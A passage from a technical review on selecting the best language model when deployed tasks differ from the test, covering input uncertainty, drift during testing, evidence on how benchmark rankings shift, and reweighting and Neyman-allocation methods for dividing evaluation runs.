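A drop in the chosen model's score after deployment doesn't by itself show that the company chose wrongly. In the example, A falls from 80% in the test to 74% with customers, and B overtakes it. But if the customer tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, A would fall by the same six points and still be the best choice. To tell these cases apart, the company has to try at least one rival on the same customer tasks.

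### Estimating the deployed distribution from data

A test designer can try to avoid a shift by using a sample of real requests to estimate the mix of requests seen in deployment, then building the test to match. The estimate will still be slightly wrong because the sample is finite. Simulation users face the same error whenever they fit an input distribution to real data, although classical selection procedures treat that distribution as known.

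Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input uncertainty and indifference-zone ranking and selection*, studied how error in the estimated input distribution affects Bechhofer's guarantee, which applies only when the best option leads by at least a chosen distance. As Song and Nelson describe the result, the guarantee fails if that distance is below a certain threshold, because PCS then has an upper limit below 1 and even infinitely many simulation runs may not reach the promised level. The threshold rises with the error, and the user doesn't know its value. Gonzalez, Milz and Song, in *Nonparametric Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons*, add that no selection procedure can separate the best option from the rest with high confidence if the error is too large compared with the gaps between options.

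In the four-model example, the limit comes from sampling error in the mix of requests used to build the test. Suppose the company samples 50 customer requests, counts the long ones and builds a test with the same mix. The true share of long requests is 40%, but the share in the sample has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The sample share falls below one third about 16% of the time, and when it does, A is the best model on the test. So the company can't choose B more than about 84% of the time, however many runs it uses.

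If two models respond to task length as A and B do, 50 requests allow a PCS of 95% only when the models differ by at least about 1.7 points in deployment. B leads by only one point, so reaching 95% would take about 150 requests. A company can't calculate these thresholds exactly in advance because they depend on the range of d and on the true mix.

Song and Nelson measured this problem by comparing 23 inventory policies. The cheapest policy cost $56.28 per period and the next cheapest $56.48. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they used 100 observations of each input to estimate demand, delivery times and the share of each order that arrives. They then applied a standard procedure that treats these estimates as exact and computes confidence intervals for the difference in cost between each policy and the best of the others. The intervals should all contain the true differences in 90% of repetitions,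 but did so in only 23.5%. The procedure wrongly declared the cheapest policy inferior in 41.9% of repetitions, and still did so in 33.7% with 400 observations of each input.

A procedure that allowed for the estimation error retained the cheapest policy in all 1,000 repetitions. The tradeoff was that it usually kept both of the top two policies instead of choosing one, and with 100 observations it returned an average of 1.82 policies. A more cautious version returned an average of 7.30.

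In the test with 400 observations, the cautious version never kept a policy that cost $72.04, but it kept a worse one, costing $74.92, in 31.7% of the repetitions. Errors in the estimates affected the cost of the $72.04 policy in nearly the same way as the costs of the two leaders, so they had little effect on the comparison. They affected the cost of the $74.92 policy quite differently, which made it harder to rule out.

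Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, summarize the 2015 result as a loss of the guarantee for some sets of candidates; others are unaffected. Song and Nelson also warn of the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that no guarantee is possible when the actual gaps between candidates are wide enough to give one. Users can make this mistake when the input distribution is uncertain, because an indifference-zone procedure is designed for the case in which every rival is exactly the chosen distance behind the best.

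Reducing this error takes more real data rather than more runs. Wu and Zhou therefore propose a version of OCBA that divides one budget between collecting data and running simulations. Gonzalez-Hodar and Song (2025), in *General-Purpose Ranking and Selection for Stochastic Simulation with Streaming Input Data*, study when a user whose data keep arriving can stop updating the model and choose with a guaranteed probability of good selection. For the company in the example, classifying another hundred requests as short or long would probably cost far less than a hundred runs and would do more to help it choose B.

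### Drift during the test

Conditions can also change during the test. Graders may become stricter, a website used in a browsing test may slow down, or a company may replace the model that scores the answers. Even if such a change affects all candidates equally, it can distort the comparison when they are tested at different times.

Suppose A's true lead over B is 2 points, and scoring becomes stricter halfway through, lowering every model's accuracy by 4 points. If the company tested B before the change and A after it, B appears to lead by 2 points. Adaptive methods can produce a milder version of the same error. Say A and B receive 500 runs each before the change, then A receives 750 and B 250. A's average falls by 2.4 points and B's by 1.3, because a larger share of A's runs came after the change. A's apparent lead shrinks to 0.9 points, although its true lead is still 2.

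*Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme form of this problem. The learner tests one candidate per round, and that candidate's mean score is a level common to all candidates minus the candidate's own gap. The level may change from round to round, but the gaps stay constant. The learner never observes the level. The setting is fixed confidence, with a preset error rate δ.

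The level may depend on earlier results, as if an opponent chose it. Any fixed rule for choosing the next candidate then fails, because an opponent who knows which candidate comes next can set the level equal to that candidate's gap. Every score then has a mean of zero, and the scores contain no information about the gaps. The learner therefore has to choose candidates at random. Real drift has no opponent behind it, but it can still coincide with a fixed schedule, for example if one model always runs at weekends.

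The usual rule for deciding when to stop also fails. It compares how well the scores fit the hypothesis that one candidate is better with how well they fit the opposite. If the rule ignores the shifts, it underestimates the noise. In a simplified version of the test, shifts that double the variance raise the error rate from δ to about √δ, for example from 5% to 22%. If the rule allows for an unknown shift in every round, it has at least one free parameter for each score, and both hypotheses fit any result equally well, so the evidence stays at zero and the test never stops.

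Zierahn and colleagues propose Importance Weights for Shifting Means (ISM), a method that divides each score by the probability with which the learner chose that candidate. Let w_A and w_B be these probabilities for candidates A and B. Each round's estimate of A's lead over B is score/w_A if A ran, −score/w_B if B ran, and zero if another candidate ran. On average, this estimate equals A's mean minus B's at the current level, so the level cancels.

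But it drops out only on average. A single round contains either A's score or B's, so the unknown level adds noise. For k candidates, the number of runs is of order

k(σ² + U²)/δ_min² × log(1/δ),

where σ² measures the noise in single scores, U is a limit on the size of the means and δ_min is the smallest gap. Without shifts, the formula has only σ² in the brackets. Zierahn and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the additional cost, apart from a constant factor of at most about 20 when the gaps are small.

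ISM was tested on four candidates with success-or-failure scores, in which the rivals trailed the best by 5, 7 and 10 points. The best candidate's success rate changed at random between 10% and 100% from round to round. With a target error rate of 10%, ISM stopped after about 28,000 to 29,500 runs on average. Track-and-Stop had needed about 4,000 for the same gaps without shifts. The shifts hardly changed the best division of runs among the candidates, so nearly all of their effect was to increase the total number of runs.

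Someone comparing language models can often avoid this loss, because two models can attempt the same task at about the same time, whereas a visitor to a website sees only one version of a page. If both runs take place under the same conditions and the shift adds the same amount to both scores, subtracting one score from the other removes that amount exactly in every round, without randomization or any limit on the shifts. As Zierahn and colleagues note, a company that knows the size of a shift can also subtract it directly and return to the ordinary problem.

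Exact pairing isn't always necessary. Zierahn and colleagues describe a 2024 study of the fixed-budget version by Phurinut Srisawad, Juergen Branke and Long Tran-Thanh, in which all candidates share a shift that changes from time to time. The estimated gaps converge to the true ones if the learner sees when each change happens and the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of runs. In the example with stricter scoring, the company could calculate A's lead separately before and after the change, then average the two figures. Each figure would estimate the same 2-point lead, so the average would too, despite the unequal numbers of runs.

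Pairing cannot remove a drift that affects the models differently. Suppose the company tests on live requests, and the share of long tasks rises steadily from 20% to 40% during the test. Running A and B on every request gives a fair comparison at each moment. A leads by an average of half a point over the whole test, but B is ahead by one point at the end. ISM's error guarantee allows the gaps to change over time only if the same candidate is best in every round. The guarantee does not hold here because A is best until the share of long tasks reaches one third, and B is best after that.

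## How far model rankings move in practice

Lower scores in deployment affect the choice of model only if the ranking changes, especially at the top. Studies often summarize rankings with a rank correlation, which can stay high even when the best model changes. In the four-model example, raising the share of long tasks from 20% to 40% swaps A and B and leaves C and D in place, which gives an unweighted Kendall's τ of 0.67. If the company had also tested twenty weaker models whose order stayed the same, τ would be 0.99, but A would still be the wrong choice.

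### Image classifiers

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models was "almost exactly preserved". Each extra percentage point of accuracy on an old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one, so gaps between models tended to widen. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites this drop in accuracy as evidence that ranks fall under a modest shift.

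Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on original and shifted data was strongly correlated for a wide range of models and shifts. Even with such a correlation, models with similar scores can change order. Suppose accuracies on the old test are spread evenly over 20 points, each point on the old test corresponds to 1.1 points on the new one, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is then 0.99, but a model with a two-point lead on the old test falls behind on the new one about 6% of the time, and a model with a half-point lead does so 35% of the time.

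Other image studies give mixed evidence on whether rankings hold on new data. *ImageNot* (2024) trained model architectures on a new dataset designed to contrast with ImageNet, and they ranked as they had on ImageNet. But a company usually deploys a finished model and doesn't retrain it for each new distribution. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested ImageNet-trained models on six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images. The models' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%, yet on several tasks higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

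### Rewording the questions

Rewording a benchmark's questions also tends to lower scores more than it changes the models' ranking. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, generated five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. Yet τ between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The models' average accuracies ranged from 24%, about chance, to 87%, which left many pairs too far apart to change places.

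In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters on MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) and AMEGA (open-ended clinical questions). They varied the inputs by replacing words with synonyms or rearranging sentences.

| Benchmark | τ after synonyms | τ after rearranging |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.87 |
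| AMEGA | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A τ of 0.98 means that about one pair of models in a hundred changed order, and 0.87 means six or seven in a hundred. Synonyms lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points, but the order hardly changed because strong models lost similar amounts. The eleven models that scored above 76% before the change each lost 8.3 to 9.7 points. On AMEGA the average loss was only 1.25 points out of 50, but 15 of the 23 models started within six points of each other, so small differences in their losses could reorder them.

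The top model changed in only one of the six combinations of benchmark and rewording, which was SQuAD with synonym substitution, scored by exact match. Mistral Large led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.4 points on the original questions and trailed by 0.5 after the substitution, a difference of four or five answers in 1,000. Close pairs also switched places on MMLU, where GPT-OSS-20b led GPT-4.1-mini by 0.7 points before synonym substitution and trailed by 0.6 afterwards.

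Scores may have fallen partly because the synonym substitutions damaged some questions. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities".

### The token allowance

The ranking can also change when the tasks stay the same but the conditions differ. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters under seven limits on the number of tokens generated per answer, between 64 and 4,096. The 56,476 runs covered GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table shows the leader at three of the limits and its lead in percentage points. An asterisk marks leads that were not statistically significant.

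| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.8 | GPT-OSS 20B, 12.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 3.2 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.3 70B, 7.8 | Llama-3.3 70B, 15.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 3.7* |
| GPQA | Llama-3 8B, 2.6* | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 1.0* |

Changing the token limit can reverse even wide leads. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B is nearly 14 points ahead at a limit of 256 tokens and at least 12 behind at 1,024. Answers cut off by the limit count as wrong, so a tight limit favours models that answer briefly. Qwen-3 32B never leads in the table, but it came first, with 86.7%, on the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished within 4,096 tokens. A company can avoid this kind of shift by testing with the limit it will use in deployment.

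The small leads at 4,096 tokens also deserve little weight because scores may vary between runs, even though Guedes de Souza and Panisson set the models to produce deterministic output. If output is deterministic and the limit only stops generation, a model that finishes an answer under one limit should give the same answer under any higher one. But on 19% of GPQA questions, Llama-3 8B finished with a correct answer under one limit and a wrong one under a higher limit. The researchers attribute this to "overthinking", but variation between runs is a more likely explanation unless the prompts mentioned the limit.

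### Unfamiliar tasks for agents

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition for agents that handle industrial maintenance. All entries used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams in the planning track changed how the agent made its plan, and teams in the execution track changed how it carried the plan out. The organizers scored the entries on 11 public scenarios, then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

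| Track | Entries | Mean public score | Mean hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.5 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

Planning scores fell by 11 points from the public to the hidden evaluation, but the rankings largely held. In execution, the public ranking did not predict the hidden one, even though scores hardly changed on average. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

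These percentages correspond to solving 8, 5 and 7 of 11 scenarios. If an entry solves 54% of such scenarios in the long run, its score on a set of 11 has a standard error of 15 points, and the difference between its scores on two such sets has a standard error of 21 points. The leader's fall of 27 points is only 1.3 standard errors, and it probably reached first place partly by luck. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and treats the result as only suggestive.

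The same paper cites a broader comparison, *General Agent Evaluation* by Elron Bandel and colleagues, which found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six varied benchmarks. If these are Spearman correlations and the scores are roughly normal, any two of the benchmarks would rank between about 17% and 39% of agent pairs in opposite orders. Choosing an agent for one kind of work by testing it on another carries this risk. Ndzomga found more stable rankings, but only between subsets of the same benchmark.

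*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well a ranking on the test predicts the ranking on other tasks. Its suggested score for agent c is

α × mean score − β × spread of its rank across shifted tests − γ × interquartile range of its scenario scores.

It leaves the weights α, β and γ open and reports no new experiments. The last term, the interquartile range, works badly when each scenario is scored 0 or 1, because it is then 1 for any accuracy between 25% and 75% and 0 outside those limits. In the four-model example, C, at 74%, would receive the full penalty, while B, at 78%, would receive none.

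### Different users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. Their framework, LENS, matches 27 training sets with evaluation prompts from a later period, another group of users or another place, for a total of 192 pairs. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each training set, which produced 81 models. GPT-4o then judged each model's responses against those of an otherwise identical model trained on prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts.

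Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different user group or place lost 88% and won 1% to 2%. The abstract's "73% average loss" is therefore the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy.

Seegmiller and Preum's results suggest that the order of candidate models would change, although they didn't rank a fixed set. They tested each user group against every other group and each place against every other place, and the loss rates varied little. A model trained on prompts from California would therefore probably beat one trained on prompts from Tokyo when the users are Californian, but lose to it when the users are in Tokyo.

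The measured similarity between sets of prompts did not predict these losses well. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.61 between prompts from different user groups, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. This may be partly because, in the comparisons over time, the twin's training data also covered the earlier months. The study covers only small models fine-tuned on one group's prompts, and larger general-purpose models may be less sensitive to who is using them.

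### Near-ties and the composition of the test

Changing the weights of a test's questions can change the order of closely ranked models, even when no questions are removed. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted the prompts in four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each. They sometimes drew the weights at random. Other times they grouped prompts on which the models had similar results, then either kept one representative prompt from each group or changed the weights within groups. Performance shifted by up to 10%, and a model's rank by up to 5 places out of 14. These are the largest changes across many weightings, none of which came from a real deployment. Keeping only representative prompts also adds noise because it shortens the test. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which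 are now several generations old.

Zheng and Yang (2026) examined pairs of nearly tied models in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* Some questions favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over equally capable models from another. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the smallest such differences and weighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using one set of models and compared rankings on another, with 204 to 673 models per benchmark. As a control, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix.

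The table covers pairs of models from different families that were at most one percentage point apart on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on selected questions | Reversed on a typical random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

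A lead of up to one point on MMLU-Pro predicted the order on the selected questions almost no better than a coin toss, which would reverse half the pairs. Yet τ for the whole ranking was between 0.90 and 0.95 on all five benchmarks, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order.

The random halves show that using fewer questions causes part of this instability, and all of it on WinoGrande. On the other four benchmarks, the selected questions reversed 17 to 29 percentage points more of the near-tied pairs than a typical random half did. This excess fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points when Zheng and Yang adjusted for the models' abilities with a different statistical method. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so a user can't correct for the effect by favouring one family. The models were public checkpoints, and the selection targeted differences between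 families, so an ordinary change in customers' tasks may reverse fewer near-ties.

OCBA assigns most of its runs to such close pairs. If B were only one point behind A in the example, the two would receive 98% of the runs. If they were tested on separate items, confirming that lead with 95% reliability would take about 8,800 runs per model, and a small change in the mix of tasks could still reverse the lead.

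## When the deployed mix is known or can be sampled

In the four-model example, the choice between A and B depends only on the share of long tasks in deployment, which a company can often find out. It may have logs from an earlier product, or it can read a few hundred customer requests and count the long ones. Once it knows that 40% of the deployed tasks are long, it can estimate every candidate's accuracy in deployment, partly from runs it has already done.

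### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that only the shares of the types change, so that each candidate's accuracy on short tasks and on long tasks is the same in deployment as in the test. Candidate i's deployed mean is then

μᵢ(Q) = Σ w_s μᵢₛ, summed over the types s,

where w_s is the deployed share of type s and μᵢₛ is the candidate's accuracy on that type. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Data-Driven Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Input Uncertainty*, make the same assumption for simulations, where the input distribution is a mixture of several components with unknown weights. One of their examples is a medical treatment for a population of patients with known subgroups in unknown proportions.

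B leads A by only one point in deployment, and that lead would disappear if A solved 58.5% of the customers' long tasks instead of the 56% it solves in the test. This could easily happen if "long" covers several kinds of work and customers bring them in different proportions than the test does. An update to one of the models, a different token limit or a stricter grader would also change the accuracies within a type. If customers bring a type of task that the test lacks, there are no scores to reweight for it.

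The company can check the assumption by running the candidates on real long requests, but estimating A's accuracy on such requests with a standard error of 1.25 points takes about 1,580 runs. A few dozen runs would reveal only large differences.

### Reweighting old runs

Importance weighting multiplies each score by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of the item's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the test. In the example, the weight depends only on the task type and is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a short task and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a long one. The average of the weighted scores has an expected value equal to the model's mean score in deployment, but it is noisier than the unweighted average. For A, the variance per run is 0.287 with weighting and 0.160 without.

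Some of this noise arises because the number of long tasks in a random sample varies. The company can remove that part by averaging the scores within each type and then combining the two averages with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If type s makes up a share p_s of the runs, the variance per run is

Σ w_s²σ_s²/p_s,

where σ_s² is the variance of a single score on type s. For A this variance is 0.120 on short tasks and 0.246 on long ones, so the result is 0.36 × 0.120/0.8 + 0.16 × 0.246/0.2, or about 0.251. Long tasks account for a fifth of the runs but nearly four fifths of this variance. If only 2% of the test tasks had been long, the variance would be about 2.0, eight times as high.

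### Choosing the mix of new runs

If the company can still run the candidates, it can draw new items from the deployed mix and take a plain average. A's variance per run is then 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.192.

It can do better by choosing how many runs to make on each type. With n_s runs on type s, the variance of the combined estimate is Σ w_s²σ_s²/n_s, and one more run on type s lowers it by about w_s²σ_s²/n_s². For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is lowest when this reduction is the same for every type, which makes n_s proportional to w_sσ_s. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It gives more runs to types that are common in deployment and to types on which the scores vary widely. The variance per run falls to (Σ w_sσ_s)², which is about 0.165 for A, with 49% of the runs on long tasks.

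The table compares the three estimates for A and B. The last column gives the number of runs per candidate needed for B to score higher than A 95% of the time, if A and B attempt separate items.

| Estimate | Share of long tasks in the runs | Variance per run, A | Variance per run, B | Runs each for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted runs from the old mix | 20% | 0.251 | 0.249 | 13,530 |
| Plain average over the deployed mix | 40% | 0.192 | 0.188 | 10,280 |
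| Neyman allocation | 49% for A, 45% for B | 0.165 | 0.181 | 9,360 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from fixing the number of runs on each type, and little from the exact shares. If exactly 40% of the runs were on long tasks, A's variance would already be 0.171. Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues (2021), in *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations*, prove a similar ordering for finding all the options that beat a control. A tester who can choose each sample's subpopulation never needs more samples than one who must follow the natural frequencies, and a tester who sees the subpopulation never needs more than one who doesn't.

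The company can also combine old and new runs. After an equal split of the original 4,000 runs, A has about 800 short runs and 200 long ones. The next 560 or so runs on A should all be long tasks, because until then A has a smaller share of long runs than Neyman allocation prescribes.

### Learning the variances

Neyman allocation requires the variances, which the company must estimate from the same runs. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, study how to do this one run at a time. If the variances were known, the best rule would be to give each run to the type with the highest value of

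w_s²σ_s²/(n_s(n_s + 1)),

which is the exact reduction in variance from one more run. If types have different prices, the user divides this value by the price, and the best shares become proportional to w_sσ_s/√c_s, where c_s is the price of a run on type s. If a long run cost four times as much as a short one, about a third of A's runs should be on long tasks instead of half.

If the company uses early variance estimates in this rule, a perfect record can stop further runs, as it can under OCBA. With five initial runs on each type, A succeeds on all five short tasks 47% of the time, and its estimated accuracy on them then stays at 100%, although its true accuracy is 86%. This would overstate A's deployed accuracy by more than eight points, which is much larger than the one-point gap.

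To avoid this, TS-Neyman randomly draws a plausible variance for each type, based on the scores so far and a prior, and applies the rule to those draws. A type with few runs has a wide range of plausible variances, so it keeps getting some runs. The shares of runs converge to those of Neyman allocation. In a test on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the squared error of TS-Neyman was within about 8% of what known variances would give, and 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers for every group. With few initial runs, rules that used the early estimates directly sometimes had more than ten times the error.

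Another option is to predict the variances with a smaller model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have a small model answer each question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varies. They then choose questions at random within each group and get correct answers, or labels, only for those. On four benchmarks, this method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

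They also tried giving each question its own probability of selection and weighting its score by the inverse of that probability. This did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. If the small model is confident about a question that the large one is unsure of, the question is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is, so a few such questions can dominate the estimate. Grouping questions limits this problem because all questions in a group have the same weight.

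The savings probably come more from the grouping than from Neyman's formula. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, before computing the shares. A question in the least certain group is therefore at most 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as one in the most certain group.

### Dividing the runs among candidates and types

The company now has to divide its runs among eight combinations of candidate and type. Wang and Zhou derive the division with the fastest decay of the probability of incorrect selection, assuming normal scores. Let αᵢₛ be the share of the budget spent on candidate i and type s, and σᵢₛ² the variance of candidate i's scores on that type. With b as the best candidate, the decay rate for rival i is

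δᵢ² / (2(Σ w_s²σ_bs²/α_bs + Σ w_s²σᵢₛ²/αᵢₛ)).

Three conditions describe the best shares:

- Within each candidate, αᵢₛ is proportional to w_sσᵢₛ, as in Neyman allocation.
- For each type, (α_bs/σ_bs)² equals the sum of (αᵢₛ/σᵢₛ)² over the rivals.
- The decay rate is the same for every rival.

Under these conditions, the company can solve the problem in two steps. It first computes each candidate's variance per run under Neyman allocation, (Σ w_sσᵢₛ)², and then uses these variances and the deployed gaps to divide the budget among the candidates. The first column of runs below shows the division from using the OCBA formula in the second step. The last column shows the division that minimizes the sum of the rivals' chances of overtaking B at this budget.

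| Candidate | Deployed accuracy | Gap | Variance per run | Share of long tasks | Runs under OCBA | Runs with smallest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.165 | 49% | 1,910 | 1,570 |
| B | 0.75 | – | 0.181 | 45% | 1,990 | 1,740 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 44% | 90 | 600 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.241 | 41% | 10 | 90 |

OCBA performs badly here. The gap between A and B is so narrow that OCBA gives C only about 90 runs and D about 10, and they overtake B 15% and 14% of the time. The summed error is 0.51, compared with 0.30 for an equal split and 0.25 for the division in the last column. OCBA relies on a large-budget approximation that was already poor for the tested gaps and is worse for the deployed ones.

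Applying OCBA to each type separately is also a mistake. On long tasks, C trails B by eight points and A trails B by ten, so OCBA would give C about 1.5 times as many long tasks as A, even though only A is close to B overall. In Wang and Zhou's simulations, an equal split usually did better than running OCBA separately within each component.

### A different model for each type

Even the best division of 4,000 runs leaves about a one-in-four chance of choosing the wrong model, because the company is trying to detect a one-point gap between two models with opposite strengths. If its software can tell short tasks from long ones in advance, the company can send the short ones to A and the long ones to B. The combined accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.78, three points higher than B's alone.

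This arrangement is also easier to test. Confirming A's five-point lead over B on short tasks with 95% reliability takes about 300 runs per model, and confirming B's eight-point lead over C on long tasks takes about 200. The deployed mix no longer affects which model is best for each type, only how much choosing the wrong one lowers the overall score.

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, study how to divide runs among types, which they call contexts, when a different model can be recommended for each type. In the worst case, the expected loss from a wrong recommendation on type s shrinks like 1/√n_s, where n_s is the number of runs on that type. Weighting each type's loss by its deployment share w_s and minimizing the total, Σ w_s/√n_s, gives runs in proportion to w_s^(2/3). Rare types therefore get more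 runs than they would under a split proportional to w_s, but fewer than under an equal split.

The benefit over sampling types as they occur depends on how uneven the mix is. With k types, the worst-case loss can fall by a factor of up to order k^(1/4), with the largest gain when one type is very common and many others are rare. In the example, the rule would put 43% of the runs on long tasks instead of 40%, and the bound would improve by only about 0.2%.

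Their algorithm for an unknown mix first takes requests as they arrive, to learn the share of each type, and then chooses which types to sample. They tested it on film ratings from 14 demographic groups, with five films to recommend. With 10,000 ratings, its average loss was about 40% lower than that of a method that always took users as they came. With 2,500 ratings, it did no better than that method. A company with a log of requests can skip the first phase, because it can count the long tasks in the log without running any model on them.

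A company might also want to compare several routers, which are programs that decide which model handles each request. If two routers send the same kind of task to the same model, the result counts as evidence about both. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues, 2026) shows how to pool results when the score depends only on an observed intermediate step and nobody knows how often each option leads to each step. Here the intermediate step would be the combination of task type and model. The paper's guarantees are for a fixed confidence, so they don't cover how to use a fixed budget. Pooling would also be misleading if one router sent the easier long tasks to B and another sent the harder ones.

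### Reweighting the results of an adaptive test

A company may learn the deployed mix only after testing. If it gave every candidate 1,000 runs from the old mix, each has about 200 long tasks to reweight. If it instead used OCBA with the tested gaps, about 47 of C's 236 runs and about 5 of D's 27 are long tasks.

Each of D's five long tasks then determines eight percentage points of its estimated deployed accuracy. The standard error of estimated deployed accuracy is nearly 11 points for D and 3.4 points for C. After reweighting, C overtakes B 8% of the time and D does so 6% of the time. The extra runs on A and B reduce the chance of error in the closest comparison to 27%, from 33% under an equal split, but the summed error rises from 0.34 to 0.41. OCBA allocated fewer runs to C and D because they were far behind on the tested mix, which left too little evidence about their performance on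 any other mix.

Eliminating models by their test accuracy can do more harm. Suppose a fifth model solved 64% of short tasks and 95% of long ones. Its accuracy on the test would be 70%, behind A, B and C, so Successive Rejects would probably drop it in the second phase. At 40% long tasks, its accuracy would be 76%, the highest of the five. The company would have some long-task scores for this model from earlier phases, but it would collect no more to confirm that the model was the best choice. Wang and Zhou prove a result for the extreme case. If the best candidate or a rival gets a zero share of the runs on some task type that occurs in deployment, the error in comparing the two no longer shrinks exponentially.

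Weighting by type can't correct the averages if a method doesn't choose items at random within each type. For example, it may select long tasks more often when the models disagree on them. The company would then also need to know each item's probability of selection.

A company that expects to reweight its results should record the type of every item and set a minimum number of runs on each type for every candidate. In the example, running C and D on 100 long tasks each would take only about 150 more runs than OCBA gave them. C's standard error on long tasks would fall from 7.2 points to 4.9, and D's from about 21 to 5.

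### When the mix becomes clear during the test

Sometimes customer requests arrive during the test. Wang and Zhou divide the process into stages. At each stage, the company uses a new batch of requests to update its estimate of the shares, treats that estimate as correct, and divides the stage's runs according to the three conditions above. If the request types are easy to recognise, the estimate is the observed share of each. Otherwise, the company estimates the shares by maximum likelihood.

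The company can reuse the old scores because it stores each candidate's average on each type of request. Suppose 30% of the first fifty requests are long. If the stored averages are accurate, A has an estimated accuracy of 77% and B has 76.5%. When the estimated share of long requests later rises to 40%, the company reweights the same averages and B moves ahead. The early error also wastes few runs, because A and B are the two closest candidates under either estimate.

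Wang and Zhou offer two procedures. One computes target shares with the same simplification as OCBA, and the other gives each run to the combination furthest below what the balance conditions require. Both eventually choose the best candidate if the numbers of requests and runs grow without limit. If these numbers grow steadily, the differences from the target shares or from the balance conditions shrink at a rate of order log ℓ/√ℓ after ℓ runs. As with OCBA, these results describe the shares, not the procedure's own probability of error.

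The guarantees also require every request to come from the same distribution. If the share of long tasks rises from month to month, an average over all past requests underestimates the current share, and the company should give more weight to recent requests.

In simulations with ten candidates, both procedures selected the best one more often than an equal split did. The advantage shrank as the number of runs per stage grew. With the largest number, all the methods did poorly, and most of the remaining error came from the estimate of the mix.

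### Buying runs or buying data

When both runs and data cost money, the company has to decide how much of each to buy. The budget version of Wu and Zhou's method gives a formula for the number of requests, M, to collect for a given division of the runs:

M = √((c_run/c_data) × Σ Nᵢ²ψᵢ²/σᵢ²), summed over the rivals.

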